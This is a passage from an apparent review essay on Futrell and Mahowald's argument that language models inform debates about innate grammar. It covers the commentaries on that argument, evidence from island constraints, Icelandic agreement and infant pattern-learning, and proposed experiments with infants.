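One experiment they cite has the same design as many artificial-grammar studies. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which every verb came right after its subject. The training sentences therefore fitted both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. In new sentences beginning *The key to the cabinets*, the networks preferred *is* to *are*, so they followed the subject rule though no training sentence had required it.

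The weak point in arguing from models to children is the amount of text that models need. Futrell and Mahowald concede that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument survives as a claim about what a child could learn from a child's input. Bazin and colleagues overlook this concession when they list Futrell and Mahowald among researchers who think language models have refuted the argument. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results, in which small models fell short of people, neither refute the argument nor show that Universal Grammar is necessary.

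Futrell and Mahowald add that nobody has shown that networks lag behind children because they lack built-in grammar. Networks designed around the tree structure of sentences learn somewhat more from the same text than other networks do, but they still fall far short of children.

### Commentaries and the reply

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries by other researchers. One supporter, the child-language researcher Ben Ambridge, would uninvent large language models if he could, but he calls them an "existence proof" that a learner can acquire a productive grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories.

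Johan Bolhuis and other nativists consider language models useless for linguistics. They argue that people have an internal system for building hierarchical structures of thought, whereas models calculate probabilities over strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, that training on strings doesn't restrict a learner to representing strings, just as learning from sound doesn't restrict a child to representing sound. That is a good answer to the claim that models could never represent hierarchy, but it doesn't address Bolhuis and colleagues' other claim, that children build such structures with little or no relevant input.

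#### Whether models learn the whole pattern

Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt raise a more specific challenge. English speakers reject *What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?* because a question word can't belong inside certain phrases, which linguists call islands. The same restriction rules out *It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need*, and applies to several other constructions and in unrelated languages. Linguists explain this with a single abstract structure that all these sentences share.

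Models can learn the restriction for some questions but may not apply it to other kinds of sentences. In 2024, Howitt and colleagues trained a model further on acceptable sentences such as *It was syntax that the humans needed*. The model then applied the restriction correctly to sentences of that type, but stopped applying it to sentences such as *Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need*. This suggests that it had learned something narrower than the pattern linguists want to explain. Later work co-written by Mahowald found shared internal structure for several related constructions. Lidz and Howitt reply that those constructions also look very similar on the surface, so the issue remains open.

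Most of the evidence also comes from English. Ármannsson and colleagues tested models on a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The most accurate model, among the best available in 2024, got 57% right, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words.

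Futrell and Mahowald reply that it would be very surprising if a general learner could learn English but couldn't, even in principle, learn other languages. That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that a model has learned the Icelandic pattern, and an existence proof covers only the patterns that some model has learned.

#### Whether the models lack built-in grammar

Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski question the distinction between strict limits and soft preferences. They note that a network's design determines which hypotheses it can represent, and that its preference for simplicity depends on that design. In their view, supposedly general biases are specialized biases of another kind. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every conceivable learner has some limits, but that the limits of large networks explain surprisingly little. They call these networks general learners because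 the networks' biases don't confine them to language.

A model could also acquire a grammatical bias during training. R. Thomas McCoy suggests that computer code, which many models receive alongside ordinary text, might teach them to expect formal structure. Success by such a model would not decide between a theory based on formal structure and one based on patterns of use. Futrell and Mahowald accept this possibility but still give more credit to theories based on use, because language models grew out of that tradition and the other tradition has produced nothing comparable.

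### The same behaviour by different means

Even a perfect match between a model and an infant wouldn't show that they learn in the same way. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have argued that a match can still be good evidence when the problem is hard, because few solutions can meet many demands at once. They call this the Contravariance Principle. Futrell and Mahowald apply it to language and cite vision as a precedent. Engineers trained a network to recognize objects, and its early layers developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, while its later layers resembled later stages of vision in primates.

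The principle gives little support to comparisons on artificial grammars, because the tasks are too easy. Futrell and Mahowald contrast vision with sorting a list of numbers, for which programmers have invented dozens of methods. Telling ABA from ABB is much more like sorting. Llama3-70B completes such patterns in three stages. Li and Webb's small transformers used a different last step, and their multilayer perceptron succeeded without attention heads.

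Philip Resnik, another commentator, doubts that the principle applies even to language as a whole, because language consists of very different subproblems. He compares models to aliens who have learned to write by reading everything people have written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists who studied dolphins would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains they could examine. That is a good reason to study models, but the comparison would be useful even if models and people used different mechanisms.

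People can perform similarly on two tasks while their brains respond differently to them. In a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, German speakers learned real Italian rules and invented rules that no human language uses. Futrell and Mahowald note that participants learned both kinds about equally well and equally fast. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same study because activity in a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region involved in language, differed between the two kinds of rule.

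The order in which a learner acquires parts of a language is a stricter test than its final performance. Children's first words are mostly names for objects. *The* and *of* come much later, although they are more common than those names. Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman contrast this with models, whose early output consists largely of *the*, commas and full stops. Models also produce correct syntax long before their sentences make sense, while children communicate with single words before they combine any.

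People and models also differ in how age or experience affects later learning. People's ability to learn grammar declines around puberty, whereas learning one language helps a model learn a second. Researchers have produced a similar decline in a model, but only by restricting changes to its weights partway through training. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman think this restriction resembles biological maturation more than an effect of experience.

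Although these comparisons concern whole languages, and a text-only model has no objects to name, they still make it unlikely that current training reproduces the course of a child's learning. Russin and colleagues' result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a single match would be, because few simple learners would benefit from grouping on one task and from mixing on another. But that evidence is much weaker if the way they prepared the model produced the benefit of grouping.

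### When a model fails and infants succeed

A model's failure shows that infants have something innate only if infants really succeed, the model did not fail for some incidental reason, and the infants did not learn the ability the model lacks before the test. ManyBabies 3 has put infants' success with ABA and ABB patterns in doubt.

Models often fail for incidental reasons. Futrell and Mahowald note that much of Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 critique of an early network that formed English past tenses concerned its unusual way of coding sounds, which later networks dropped. The training task can also affect which rule a network learns. In one experiment, recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same sentences with a more realistic objective, and those networks learned a rule based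 on sentence structure.

When people have an ability that a model lacks, they may have learned it. The adults who did best in Han and McClelland's experiment had put the five names in order. People have seen many rankings by adulthood, so this advantage doesn't suggest that the ability is innate.

#### Amount and variety of input

A seven-month-old may have heard between two and six million words before entering the laboratory, based on estimates in the commentaries of about four million to ten million words a year. A network that starts from random weights and receives only the session's strings has no such experience. If the network fails where infants succeed, the infants' earlier listening could explain the difference.

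Word counts can also mislead when a corpus contains a lot of repetition. Andrew Lampinen mentions a training corpus in which one 61-word sentence occurs more than 60,000 times. Those repetitions add over 3.5 million words to a simple count, which Lampinen estimates is close to a year of a child's experience, but a learner would get almost nothing new from them after the first few.

Lampinen argues that variety of experience often matters more than quantity, even when the variety seems unrelated to grammar. In an earlier experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, computer agents learned to follow instructions about objects. Agents that moved around a three-dimensional environment understood new combinations of words much better than those that had seen only still images of it. Children also have this kind of varied experience, which most networks in artificial-grammar research have lacked.

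#### Speech and social interaction

Text makes some things easier for a model, because every occurrence of a word looks the same, but it leaves out intonation and rhythm. Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers should work more with recorded speech. They also think critics underestimate text, because much of the internet is informal conversation. That may be true of a large model's training data, but it doesn't help explain how infants learn before they can read.

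Children also learn language with people who respond to them. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children learning English benefit little from speech they only overhear. Lampinen adds that models lack gestures and shared attention. Jennifer Culbertson and colleagues argue in another commentary that the need to communicate keeps languages useful, since a language shaped only by pressure to be predictable could become too simple to express much. Futrell and Mahowald largely agree and expect progress from AI agents that use language to get things done.

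Earlier interaction with people may explain why an infant arrives at a looking-time session better prepared than a model. It can't explain differences that arise during a typical session, because the infant is listening to recordings and nobody responds to it.

#### Languages that children create

The best evidence that children contribute something of their own to language comes from deaf children and doesn't depend on models. Some deaf children grow up without access to a sign language and invent gestures to communicate with their families. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman point out that these systems, known as homesign, distinguish parts of speech and mark who did what to whom, while the gestures of the children's hearing relatives do this much less or not at all. At a school for deaf children in Nicaragua, pupils created a shared sign language, and each new group made it more systematic.

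These children went beyond the language around them, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. But it is unclear whether what they added was specific to language. It could also reflect how people think about objects and events, combined with a need to be understood. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman conclude only that innate mechanisms for language remain possible.

### Testing a model's mechanism in infants

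Treating a model's mechanism as a hypothesis about infants requires the fewest assumptions, because experiments with infants can then test it. It is too early to call such hypotheses strong for infants, although Futrell and Mahowald regard the circuits found in language models as strong hypotheses about the brain. A hypothesis is useful only if it predicts something measurable that competing explanations don't. For example, Llama3-70B's circuit compares items within each example before it applies the pattern to a new one. An infant that did the same should react when a syllable repeats, but so should an infant that only notices repetitions.

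Julie Kallini and Christopher Potts stress that researchers also need to state which part of a model corresponds to which part of human thinking. For example, they suggest limiting a model's nearly perfect memory of its prompt to make it more like a person's. If this made the model's errors more like people's, it would support the idea that limited memory shapes which languages people find easy.

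Russin and colleagues' work suggests a way to test whether infants learn as a prepared network does in context or as a network does in its weights. Infants could hear two patterns, each in a different voice, with the strings either grouped by pattern or mixed together. The first kind of learning should benefit from grouping and fade quickly, while the second should benefit from mixing and last longer.

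The main obstacle is the number of infants needed. Suppose the better arrangement produced an effect of 0.25, the average in Rabagliati and colleagues' meta-analysis, and the other produced none. An experiment would need about 250 infants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. ABA and ABB would also be poor choices for the two patterns, given the result of ManyBabies 3.

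Researchers can also use McCoy and Griffiths' procedure to build a linguistic theory into a network. McCoy and colleagues did this in 2020 with a theory of which syllable structures languages allow. The prepared network needed 100 examples to learn a new language that fitted the theory, compared with 20,000 for an ordinary network. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but needed far more examples.

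That last result suggests that if children's biases resemble the network's, children should find the forbidden patterns hard to learn but not impossible, which differs from the original theory's prediction. Raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical, as Kallini and Potts note, but hearing a few minutes of strings that follow one unusual rule would be harmless. Such a session could show whether infants learn the unusual rule more slowly than an ordinary one. If they showed no learning, it would be hard to tell whether they were unable to learn the rule or the session was too short.
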